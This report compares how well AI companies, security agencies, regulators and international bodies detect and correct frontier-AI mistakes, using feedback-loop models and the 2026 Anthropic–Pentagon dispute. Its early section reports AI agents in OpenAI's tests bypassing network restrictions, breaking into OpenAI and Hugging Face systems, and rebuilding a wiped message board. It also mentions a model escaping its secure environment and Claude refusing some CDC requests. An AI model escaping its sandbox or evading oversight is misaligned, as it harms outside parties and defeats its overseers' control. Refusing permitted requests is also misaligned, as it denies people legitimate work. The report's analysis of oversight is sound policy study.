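# Which institutions are best at detecting and correcting mistakes in frontier AI: companies, security agencies, regulators or international bodies

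## What a feedback loop is and which actors are compared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including models that their developers have not released. A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of these models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest of these companies said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

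People who agree that frontier AI is dangerous still disagree about whom to trust with it. Some would leave it to the companies, under pressure from competitors and the courts. Others want national security agencies, an independent regulator or an international body in charge. Much of this disagreement is about mistakes, which any institution that builds or polices frontier AI will make. The institutions differ in how likely they are to notice and correct them. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), which is about large populations of AI agents, states the general principle that a group can reach reliable results without eliminating individual errors if its members can identify and correct them.

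### The stages of the loop

An error-correcting feedback loop is the chain of events by which that happens. It has five stages:

1. Someone notices the mistake.
2. News of it reaches a person with the power to act.
3. That person has a reason to act.
4. The fix works.
5. Someone checks that it worked.

To notice a mistake, an institution has to understand the signs it sees. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The same episode shows why the last two stages are separate. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped the message board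 on which they communicated, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting.

Some organisations shorten the chain by design. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. The worker who notices a problem can act without waiting for a report to reach a manager who is willing to hear it.

A loop can also close in one organisation but not in others. In European guidelines on learning from accidents, ESReDA (2015) distinguishes learning within an organisation from learning between organisations and learning across society, which includes changes to regulations and standards. If one AI company fixes a fault without disclosing it, its competitors may make the same mistake.

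### Four actors and two roles

This report compares four kinds of actor. Private developers are the companies that train frontier models. National security agencies are the parts of a state that deal with defence and intelligence. Independent regulators are public bodies with legal powers over an industry and some protection from day-to-day political control. International bodies are organisations that states create by agreement.

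Each of these institutions can be an operator, which runs the dangerous activity, an overseer, which watches an operator, or both. Developers are the obvious operators today, but they also oversee themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, points out that under their voluntary commitments the companies define what safety means, test whether they meet their own standards and interpret the results. Private organisations could also oversee the work of others. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers opt in to supervision by competing private bodies that the government would authorise and oversee.

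Security agencies already act as overseers in the United States. The director of national intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump announced in October 2026. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), a defence undersecretary is to build the system AI companies will use to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition regulator, helps lead the task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), so the categories of security agency and regulator overlap.

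A government could go further and become the operator. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" in which the American government itself races to develop advanced AI. They would prefer states to jointly build the means to monitor dangerous AI work and to halt it if they choose. International bodies would then be overseers, though they would become operators if states built a joint laboratory, as they did for particle physics at CERN.

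An actor's role affects what it knows and what it wants. Operators tend to learn of their own mistakes first, but they also tend to lose the most by admitting them. Overseers have less to hide, but they learn of mistakes later and often know only what the operator tells them. An organisation that is both operator and overseer has the operator's information but assesses its own work.

### Exit and voice

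The third stage, a reason to act, depends more on outside pressure than on good character. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a failing organisation. People can leave (exit), or they can stay, complain and press for change (voice). Exit hurts an organisation quickly, but a company that loses customers knows that something is wrong but not what. People who complain can say what the fault is, though complaining takes effort and managers can ignore it. Hirschman also saw that exit and voice can undercut each other, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses its best critics.

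Both responses occurred at Anthropic in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned and said the AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's tests of whether its safety methods hold up, stayed and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

The four actors face very different mixes of these pressures. A developer's customers can switch to a rival within days. Citizens can't easily leave their state, so they rely on voice to correct a security agency, through elections, courts and the press, but voice requires information that the agency keeps secret. Member states can quit an international body or argue inside it. People harmed by an AI system they never bought or voted for have no exit from any of the four.

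### Market failure, government failure and public choice

Economists call that last problem an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. It is a standard form of market failure, in which buying and selling leave society worse off than it could be. Brookings (2016) gives the traditional list of failures that governments try to repair: market power, imperfect information, externalities, and socially desirable services that private firms would not supply. Frontier AI plausibly involves all four. A developer that bears only part of the cost of a disaster has too little reason to prevent one, and outsiders can't judge its models well enough to punish it in advance.

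A government will not necessarily do better. In *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"*, Wolf (1978) explained why public remedies go wrong in predictable ways, a problem now usually called government failure. He named four sources. The first is "internalities", which are an agency's internal goals, such as a bigger budget, that come to replace its public purpose. The others are redundant and rising costs, side effects of the policy itself, and unfair distribution of power as well as money. Wolf therefore argued that market failure is a necessary but not sufficient reason for intervention, since the market's actual faults have to be compared with the likely faults of government intervention. In a later article, *Market and Non-Market Failures* (1987), he added that the choice between markets and governments is not a pure one. This fits frontier AI, where an intelligence chief may supervise private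 firms and private firms may one day supervise each other.

Public choice scholarship takes this comparison furthest. It studies politics on the assumption that voters, officials and politicians respond to their own incentives, as buyers and sellers do. Econlib's introduction to the field says that people's motives are mixed and stay mixed when they move from business to government, so an official may sincerely care about the public, as may an entrepreneur. If the two behave differently, the rules they work under should explain why. Consumers usually get what they choose to buy, while a single vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study policy in detail. An official may feel no loss when a programme fails, yet may still have strong reasons to protect its staff and jurisdiction. Small organised groups with much to gain can out-bargain a public whose members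 each lose a little, which is one route to regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to favour the interests of those it regulates.

The assumption keeps the comparison of AI overseers fair. Someone who distrusts AI companies because they seek profit can't assume that a ministry seeks only safety, and someone who distrusts ministries can't assume it of companies. The assumption also rules out explanations such as "the government will step in" or "the company will fix it", because a particular person has to notice the mistake, report it or decide what to do. The useful facts are what that person knows and what happens to them if they speak up.

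### Two kinds of mistake

An overseer of frontier AI can allow something harmful, such as the release of a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. It can also block something useful, for example by causing a long delay to a model that could have sped up the search for new medicines.

A harmful release produces victims, headlines and perhaps a lawsuit. When an overseer wrongly blocks a model that would have helped patients, those patients never learn what they lost, so nobody complains. An official who hears only about harmful releases will drift towards refusing everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sick. The published rate looks excellent because it leaves out the patients harmed by being refused. A developer has the opposite bias, because it loses revenue with every week of delay but may bear little of the risk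 to other people.

A strong loop must therefore detect both kinds of mistake, or it will correct its owner in only one direction. The two can still be given different weights. If one mistake could kill millions and the other would slow growth for a year, a sensible overseer will accept many of the second to avoid one of the first, but it needs to know how many it is accepting. Even Barnett and Scher, who regard a halt as the most credible way to avoid human extinction, list slower benefits from AI among the drawbacks of a halt.

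### A simple model

A loop works only if every stage works, and this allows a small piece of arithmetic. The chance that a mistake ends in a working fix is

chance of noticing × chance that the news reaches someone with power × chance that this person acts × chance that the fix works.

Each figure is the chance that a mistake passes that stage, given that it has passed the earlier ones. For example, an overseer might have invented figures of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Each is fairly high, but their product is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.30, so about seven in ten mistakes go uncorrected. The product can never exceed the smallest figure, and a given increase raises it most at the weakest stage. Raising the 0.6 to 0.7 lifts the product to about 0.35, whereas raising the 0.9 for noticing to 1 lifts it only to about 0.34.

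The fifth stage, checking repairs, affects the total differently because a good repair works whether or not anyone inspects it. Checking raises the total only by catching failed repairs. If an inspector catches half of them and each gets a second attempt with the same odds, the total rises from 0.30 to about 0.33. The gain is modest because most mistakes in this example never reach the repair stage. Without checks, though, nobody would know that the total was 0.30 rather than 0.80.

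Research on industrial safety has tried to measure a chain of this sort. In *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) divided the process into 11 steps in four stages and surveyed Dutch safety professionals. Of the 303 who gave complete answers, drawn from seven sectors, 65% thought their organisation investigated incidents well, 60% thought it planned remedies well, 51% thought it carried them out well and 38% thought it evaluated them well. Multiplying the four percentages gives just under 8%, which the researchers interpreted as the share of possible learning that organisations use.

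The 8% figure is probably too low. It comes from multiplying shares of respondents, which is right only if doing well at one stage has no bearing on doing well at the next. In this survey the ratings rose and fell together, so the share of organisations good at all four stages could be well above 8%, though it can't exceed 38%. The pattern across the stages is more convincing. Nearly all respondents (98%) had a formal procedure for reporting incidents, but only 53% had one for evaluating the remedy. Asked for the main bottleneck, they most often chose evaluation (20%) and then reporting (19%), which suggests that having a formal procedure is not enough to get people to report. In case studies at three companies, Drupsteen and colleagues found no example of anyone checking whether a remedy had actually prevented further incidents. These are the opinions of safety staff in one country, and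 none of the sectors was AI, but they suggest that an institution shouldn't be judged by its first stage alone.

The model also includes feedback delay, the time from the first sign of a mistake to its effective correction. The loop is useful only if this delay is shorter than the time from that first sign to irreversible harm. If half of the successful fixes arrive too late (again an invented figure), the chance of a useful correction falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an irreversible decision is under control only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. They want AI companies to publish how long they take to build and how long they take to check. When the first sign of a mistake would be the disaster itself, the loop has to rely on tests and near misses, which are failures that could have caused great harm but did not.

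### What makes one loop stronger than another

Four measures follow from the model, and an actor can do well on one and badly on the next.

Reach is the range of mistakes, of both kinds, that a loop can detect in its first stage, including mistakes in secret projects and in other countries. For example, a national regulator may see everything at a domestic company but nothing at a foreign laboratory.

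Independence is how separate the people who judge a mistake are from the people who made it in pay, promotion and budget. It affects whether bad news is passed on and whether the final check is honest. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* explains why AI companies' voluntary commitments do poorly on independence, but it also credits the companies with a real capacity to correct themselves, since several have delayed or restricted a release after their own tests.

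Force is the power to make somebody change what they are doing. Outside evaluators of frontier models can mostly just examine them and give warnings. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", which are failures at the second and fourth stages of the loop. But Stan noted that its first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Formal powers are weak evidence of force in any case. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a stop authority nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact", and they would rather count the decisions that changed after a challenge.

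Speed is the feedback delay compared with the time to irreversible harm. A court may have more independence and force than any company safety team but still rule years after the model has gone out of use. Two loops that cover the same mistake can compensate for each other's delays or missed detections, unless a common-mode failure, a single fault that affects both, disables them together.

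## The case for private developers under competition and the courts

A private developer answers to many people who don't need its permission to act. Someone its model injures can sue, a regulator can order it to stop, customers and engineers can leave, and a rival can win business by doing better. When a state builds frontier AI itself, the same government runs the project, decides what stays secret and often has to agree before anyone can sue it. The case for private developers is that more outsiders can correct them, and it holds even if executives are no more honest than officials.

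The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, is the usual cautionary example of a state-run project. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the project, and they knew very little about it. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Voters can't correct a programme that most of their representatives have never heard of. A peacetime project might have more oversight, but its managers would have similar reasons for secrecy.

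One weakness in the case is that customers react to harms they experience themselves. A bank that uses a model to write software has little reason to drop it if the same model helps a stranger design a pathogen. Defenders of private development would leave those harms to courts and regulators, but the company holds most of the information they need. Bostrom lists reasons why several leading AI companies had chosen not to go public by 2025. A stock market listing would have brought disclosure duties, whistleblower rules, activist investors and possibly more lawsuits. Such pressures help make a company correct its mistakes, but they also gave these companies reason to stay private. The defenders' best reply is that a court can order a company to hand over its records, while a security agency can often claim that its own must stay secret.

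### Open global investment and the dual veto

In Bostrom's model, one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human mental work. Their home country's government sets the safety rules, and investors all over the world can buy shares. Bostrom thinks the present arrangement roughly matches this model. He offers the model as an option to compare with others and is not strongly convinced that it is the best.

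In a full version with a single American company, foreign governments could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The American government could still block a product or halt development until the company met safety standards, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell. To make that promise believable, the company could place data centres in several countries, and even design them to run only while enough foreign governments kept sending an approval code.

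This gives people outside the United States some influence. A foreign government could vote its shares or bar the company from its market. If the company had a legal duty to pursue a public mission, Bostrom thinks a foreign government could also sue it in American courts for neglecting that mission. An American national project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The national project scores about 0.96, even if all Americans had an equal say, and world share ownership scores an estimated 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are very unequal, and the second figure measures ownership rather than control. His illustration includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, which would concentrate control further.

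The "dual veto", as Bostrom calls it, is the most important part of the corporate model for correcting mistakes. A government that runs its own project can proceed on its own judgement, whereas a corporate project needs the assent of both the company and the government. If each would wrongly approve 30% of harmful projects, and their errors were independent, together they would approve only 9%. But if each also wrongly refused 20% of useful projects, the share of useful projects that go ahead would fall from 80% to 64%.

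The gain depends on that independence, but another part of the model weakens it. Bostrom wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they will defend the company against seizure. A senator with a large holding would also have a reason to oppose an expensive safety order.

The company's half of the veto is weak for a different reason, which is that a company's refusal stops a project only if nobody else can do the work. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before. A few hours later, OpenAI agreed in principle to take Anthropic's place, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had received guarantees on the same two uses. Schneier on Security's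 *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) points out that the department had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so it had alternatives even if every large company had refused. Bostrom recognises the problem and says that anyone who wants the leading developer to have real influence should prefer one company, or very few.

### Several developers or one authority

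Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, drew nearly the opposite lesson from Anthropic's dispute. In his March 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he argues that nobody is qualified to oversee the development of superintelligence. He says companies may be a poor choice, but that doesn't make the Pentagon or the White House a better one. He expects AI systems to do nearly all military, government and private work within 20 years, which would give enormous power to whoever decides what those systems refuse to do. He would rather have several companies train models on different principles and let users choose.

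Patel also distrusts a purpose-built AI regulator. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that a government could apply them to a model that refuses to help with surveillance. He compares AI to industrialisation, which also produced terrible weapons. Free societies restricted those weapons without taking control of every factory, and he would similarly ban specific destructive uses of AI.

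Patel's argument depends on a forecast that many companies will continue to compete at each layer of the AI supply chain. He agrees that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might use them to take over the world, it shouldn't be a private company.

Having several developers helps to correct some mistakes. If one company trains its models badly, customers can go elsewhere, and its rivals have a commercial reason to publicise the fault. A single authority that made the same mistake could impose it on everyone. But having several developers does little about a mistake that only one of them needs to make, such as releasing a model that can design a pathogen. Patel concedes a version of this when he expects that, within 12 months of the leading companies refusing to assist with surveillance, some other vendor would be able and willing to do it. He wants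 laws and political norms to restrict what governments may do with AI, and competition between companies can't supply those.

### The objection from racing

Competition can also make each developer less careful. Suppose two evenly matched companies are competing for a prize worth 100 to whichever releases its model first. Each can run six months of extra safety tests or skip them. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, worth 50. If only one skips the tests, it wins. Each company that skips them adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company 200 and the rest of the world far more. With these invented figures, a company's expected results are:

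| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 50 | −10 |
| **Company skips** | 90 | 30 |

Each company does better by skipping testing, whether or not its rival tests. Both therefore skip it and expect 30, although each would expect 50 if both tested. The table leaves out the world's losses because neither company bears them.

A court could make the company that caused the disaster pay for it. But in this example, testing would become the better choice only if that company's total loss exceeded 1,000, ten times the prize. A company without that much money would be judgment-proof, or unable to pay for the harm it caused. Requiring both companies to test would be simpler.

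Patel accepts that safety research, safeguards against misuse and a slower pace of automated AI research all burden the company that adopts them, and that they achieve little unless the whole industry follows. He grants that regulation could help with this problem, but he fears what a government would do with the power. He therefore disagrees with supporters of regulation about which danger is greater.

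Bostrom's first reply is that his model works with a single company. The government could license only one developer or force a merger, and a company with a long lead would have time to pause and add safeguards. This would stop the domestic race, but customers and staff could no longer leave for a rival, which removes one of the main reasons to think companies can be corrected.

Bostrom's second reply is that nationalisation wouldn't end the race either. A foreign power with no stake in an American state project would have more reason to build its own than one that could buy shares in an American company. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the race is purely a commercial problem. He admits that the shares foreigners can buy today aren't enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

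Both replies rely on the government to make developers careful, so they support private operation under a strong overseer, which is a narrower position than trusting the market.

### Competing private overseers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that the overseers should compete as well. His scheme would work as follows:

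1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private oversight bodies. They must have technical expertise and be independent of the AI industry.
2. Each body publishes safety and security standards, and developers decide whether to join one.
3. The body certifies developers that meet its standards and audits them once a year.
4. Certified developers gain a safe harbour, which means that victims can't bring injury or property damage claims against them when a user misuses a model.
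5. A developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its overseer withdraws the certificate.
6. The commission regularly audits the private bodies too, and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations.

Under the safe harbour, developers would still be subject to consumer protection and civil rights laws, and they would still be liable for their own use of their models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from its developer's secure environment and harms outsiders. The safe harbour would therefore probably not have covered OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

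Ball prefers several overseers to one regulator partly for public choice reasons. The AI industry might capture a regulator, but so might doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies, all of whom could lose business to AI. A single regulator would give them one place to lobby for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review a model's work. Competition among overseers would also let a developer leave one whose rules had become needlessly expensive.

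If developers can leave a wasteful overseer, they can also leave a strict one, so overseers may compete to be lenient. Ball's proposal makes leniency risky for every client. If a lax overseer certifies companies A and B, and B's model then causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the overseer's licence. Company A then loses its legal protection too, which gives it a reason to avoid lax overseers from the start.

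This is a sensible incentive, but it works only if the commission is willing to revoke licences. If one overseer had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits, and they would lobby hard against it. In Ball's example, the penalty also comes only after a major harm. The scheme doesn't solve the racing problem either, since a developer that dislikes every set of standards can decline to join and accept the ordinary risk of being sued.

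In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a California law that resembles part of the scheme. The system is voluntary, and the verifiers must be independent of the companies they assess, as the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* explains. The March 2025 version of the bill would have given developers immunity from civil claims over certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later draft replaced this with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. The legislature's summary of the final law, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), includes neither protection.

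California has thus kept the private assessors but dropped what Ball considered the main reason for developers to join. Victims keep their right to sue, but developers have less to gain from an assessment. Ball also expected certification to help companies win cautious corporate customers, and the new law will test whether that is enough to persuade developers to join.

### What the position predicts

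If companies really are the more correctable operators, several things should be true:

- With other dangerous technologies, private operators should have admitted and fixed their mistakes sooner than state operators doing similar work.
- Customers, investors or employees should act against a careless developer before a disaster. If they act only afterwards, they offer little protection against irreversible harm.
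- Courts should make developers pay enough to change their behaviour, and should do so while the models in question are still in use.
- A company's refusal should stop a harmful project or at least slow it down. The Pentagon's quick agreement with OpenAI counts against this, although less so if OpenAI's guarantees hold.
- Developers should volunteer for independent assessment, and strict assessors should keep their clients.
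- Companies should not cut safety testing when a rival is about to release a better model.
- The field should stay crowded. If one developer gains a lead that nobody can close, then by Patel's own test it should no longer be in private hands.

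## The case for control by national governments and their security agencies

People who want governments in charge of frontier AI start from the possibility that a company with an unbeatable lead might also hold military power that no court could take away. They say such power should belong to officials whom voters can replace, judges can overrule and a legislature can refuse to fund.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave this view its best-known form in "The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the American government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought a start-up couldn't stop Chinese spies from stealing its models, and he didn't want a chief executive to command a decisive weapon. He expected the companies to go on doing much of the technical work, much as Boeing and Lockheed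 Martin do for the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner said he had no illusions about government and would normally oppose this level of government involvement in an industry. But he trusted a chain of command and a constitution tested over two centuries more than a company's improvised rules.

### Elected officials and unelected executives

In February 2026, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asked what should decide how AI may be used, if not the laws of an elected Congress. Voters didn't choose Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and can't remove him. Thompson also quoted Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, who thinks even modest contract limits give real power to whoever interprets them, because someone has to decide what counts as autonomous, or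 whether parking a carrier group off a hostile coast is defensive. Luckey wants elected leaders to make those decisions.

This is a serious argument about correcting mistakes as well as about legitimacy. If Congress sees that the military is misusing AI, it can change the law for every agency and supplier at once, whereas Anthropic's contract restrained only Anthropic's customers.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for "all lawful uses", but the law may be out of date. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A person would need a long time to build a profile of one citizen from these records, but AI could do it for millions. Thompson shares this worry and proposes new laws and stronger oversight. Democratic correction therefore depends on how quickly Congress acts, and until it passes such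 laws, the executive branch decides for itself how far to go.

Thompson's second, separate argument is that if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, the United States can't tolerate a company that uses it to build a rival centre of power. He says that either the company accepts a subordinate position or the government destroys it or removes its leader. The economist Noah Smith agrees in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argues that a state has to hold a monopoly on force, which is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs.

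Smith was replying to Dean Ball, whose scheme for private oversight is described in the previous section. Ball conceded that the military probably shouldn't accept policy limits from a supplier, but he thought the rational response was to cancel the contract. He said that by threatening to ruin the company, the government showed every investor that they must accept its terms or lose their business. Smith answered that property rights can't settle who holds a superweapon. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Thompson himself says that current models are nowhere near rivalling the American military. A state could insist on final authority over a future superweapon without punishing a supplier over today's models.

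The argument from force also gives little reason to think that states would detect or correct mistakes well. Smith applies it to any nation-state, "a republic, a democracy, or otherwise", so it would justify control by a dictatorship as much as by a democracy. It explains why states will probably take control of very powerful AI, but anyone who wants them to use it well has to rely on elections, courts and legislatures.

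### Public laboratories for public purposes

Others want public ownership because they distrust the profit motive, not because they are concerned about weapons. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. The research and product teams would become national laboratories under congressional oversight. The data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and strictly regulated prices. Staff would earn civil service pay. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

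Schneier and Sanders want models that are open to inspection and serve the public, and they would give up pursuing artificial general intelligence. Aschenbrenner's project would pursue superintelligence in secret within a security agency. Outside researchers could find and publish faults in the open models, whereas Aschenbrenner's project would have to keep most of its faults secret from the people who might notice them. Someone who supports public ownership for the sake of openness therefore has little reason to support a military project, even though a ministry might own both.

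If an open public laboratory produced a model with great military value, security officials would press to classify it. Schneier and Sanders don't say in their public-service proposal whether the officials would succeed.

### Control without ownership

A government can direct a company without owning it. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), argued that a new Manhattan Project was legally, politically and practically unlikely in an industry with so much private money and so many people. They expected the American government to keep full nationalisation as a last resort and to increase its control gradually, using whichever legal powers its security concerns seemed to require. This would make regulation harder to distinguish from nationalisation.

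The Pentagon's conduct towards Anthropic fits this forecast. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to shut the company out of military business or to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel a firm to supply the government, and neither threat involved buying shares in Anthropic.

Soft control has an advantage over outright ownership for correcting mistakes, because it leaves a private company that has its own interest in challenging the government and can do so in public and in court. But it also makes blame harder to assign. After an accident, the company could say it was following orders, while officials could say they had relied on their contractor. Under outright ownership, voters would know whom to blame.

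### Budgets without bankruptcy

Public choice scholars doubt that an agency in this position would want to find its own mistakes. The economist William Niskanen, who had worked in the Pentagon, set out the classic model in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of an agency wants the largest budget available. The agency is usually the only supplier of its service and knows the true costs better than the legislature does. It can therefore offer the legislature a whole programme at a single price, to accept or reject.

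Suppose a legislature values one large AI training run at 100 and each further run at 10 less than the one before, and each run costs 65. It would do best to fund four runs, which are worth 340 and cost 260. But an agency that hides the cost of a single run can offer eight for 520. The legislature has no reason to refuse, because the eight together are worth 520 to it, although the last is worth only 30 and costs 65. In this example the agency carries out twice as many runs as it should, and the public gains nothing. The agency's head also has a reason to play down any sign that the extra runs are dangerous.

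The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a related problem, the "soft budget constraint", in the state-owned firms of socialist countries. Managers who expected the state to cover their losses paid less attention to costs and failures. A ministry can fund a hopeless project for decades, whereas a private firm with a hopeless product eventually goes bankrupt, even if its managers never admit the mistake. A single national project would also lack a domestic rival whose better results might reveal its mistakes.

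Kornai's point is a problem for Schneier and Sanders's plan, because the state would take over companies that had already failed financially. It is also a problem for defenders of private developers, because a company that the government considers too important to lose can expect a rescue, which makes its budget soft too.

A good reply to Niskanen is that officials care about more than budgets. Niskanen later revised his model to say that officials want the part of the budget they can spend freely. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson showed that agencies often turn down growth that would threaten their independence or reputation. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI out of drug enforcement, which he feared would corrupt its agents. Officials also work under laws that judges enforce and professional codes that colleagues take seriously. Their political superiors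 face elections, although how well voters punish risk before a disaster is a separate question.

The reply weakens Niskanen's prediction about size more than his point about information. Honest officials can still be wrong, and a legislature that learns about a project only from the people running it can't tell when they are. A state project would need safeguards that its head couldn't remove, such as a testing team with a separate budget, and members of Congress with security clearance and their own technical staff. Inspectors general (the watchdogs inside American agencies) and Congress's audit office already do some work of this kind, but secrecy would make all of it harder.

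### Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute of 2026 tested several of these claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an initially good working relationship. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits technically or see how the military used its model. With the limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a contract worth up to $200 million.

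That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept the two limits. It said existing law hadn't anticipated AI surveillance and Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act on the ground that it was essential to national security.

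Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo, emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

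Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, the designation under a procurement law known as section 4713 went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. The company challenged the other designation, and the two public orders, before a trial judge in San Francisco. The case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and the San Francisco order give these dates:

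| Date in 2026 | Days after the 27 February orders | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 10 | Anthropic sues in both courts |
| 26 March | 27 | San Francisco judge temporarily blocks both orders and one designation |
| 8 April | 40 | Washington court leaves the other designation in force |
| 27 August | 181 | San Francisco judge rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | 210 | Washington court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
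| 13 October | 228 | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no proper chance to respond first. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The appeals court majority in Washington rejected the claim of retaliation and found the designation reasonable, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

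The evidence before Judge Lin makes a remote shutdown look implausible. Nobody disputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before use. Officials had fallen back on arguing that Anthropic might secretly train its moral views into a future model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That concern has some basis, because in 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But tests can check for unexpected refusals, and the Pentagon didn't explain why its own would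 miss them.

As of 20 November, the full Washington court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Washington ruling keeps Anthropic out of military contracts, while Judge Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on its technology across the government and among contractors.

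### Which check on the government acted

A trial judge acted first, 27 days after the two orders and 17 days after Anthropic sued. That is quick for a court, and it probably saved the company a lot of business, since more than a hundred corporate customers had already contacted Anthropic in alarm.

The checks inside the government did much less. Before excluding a supplier under the law at issue in San Francisco, the secretary must consult officials, find in writing that no milder measure would do, and notify congressional committees, but he does not need their consent. Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, but the four-page memo justifying it is dated 2 March. Neither the memo nor the letters to Congress described any milder measure the Pentagon had considered. Voters had no say before the November elections, in which neither Trump nor Hegseth was a candidate.

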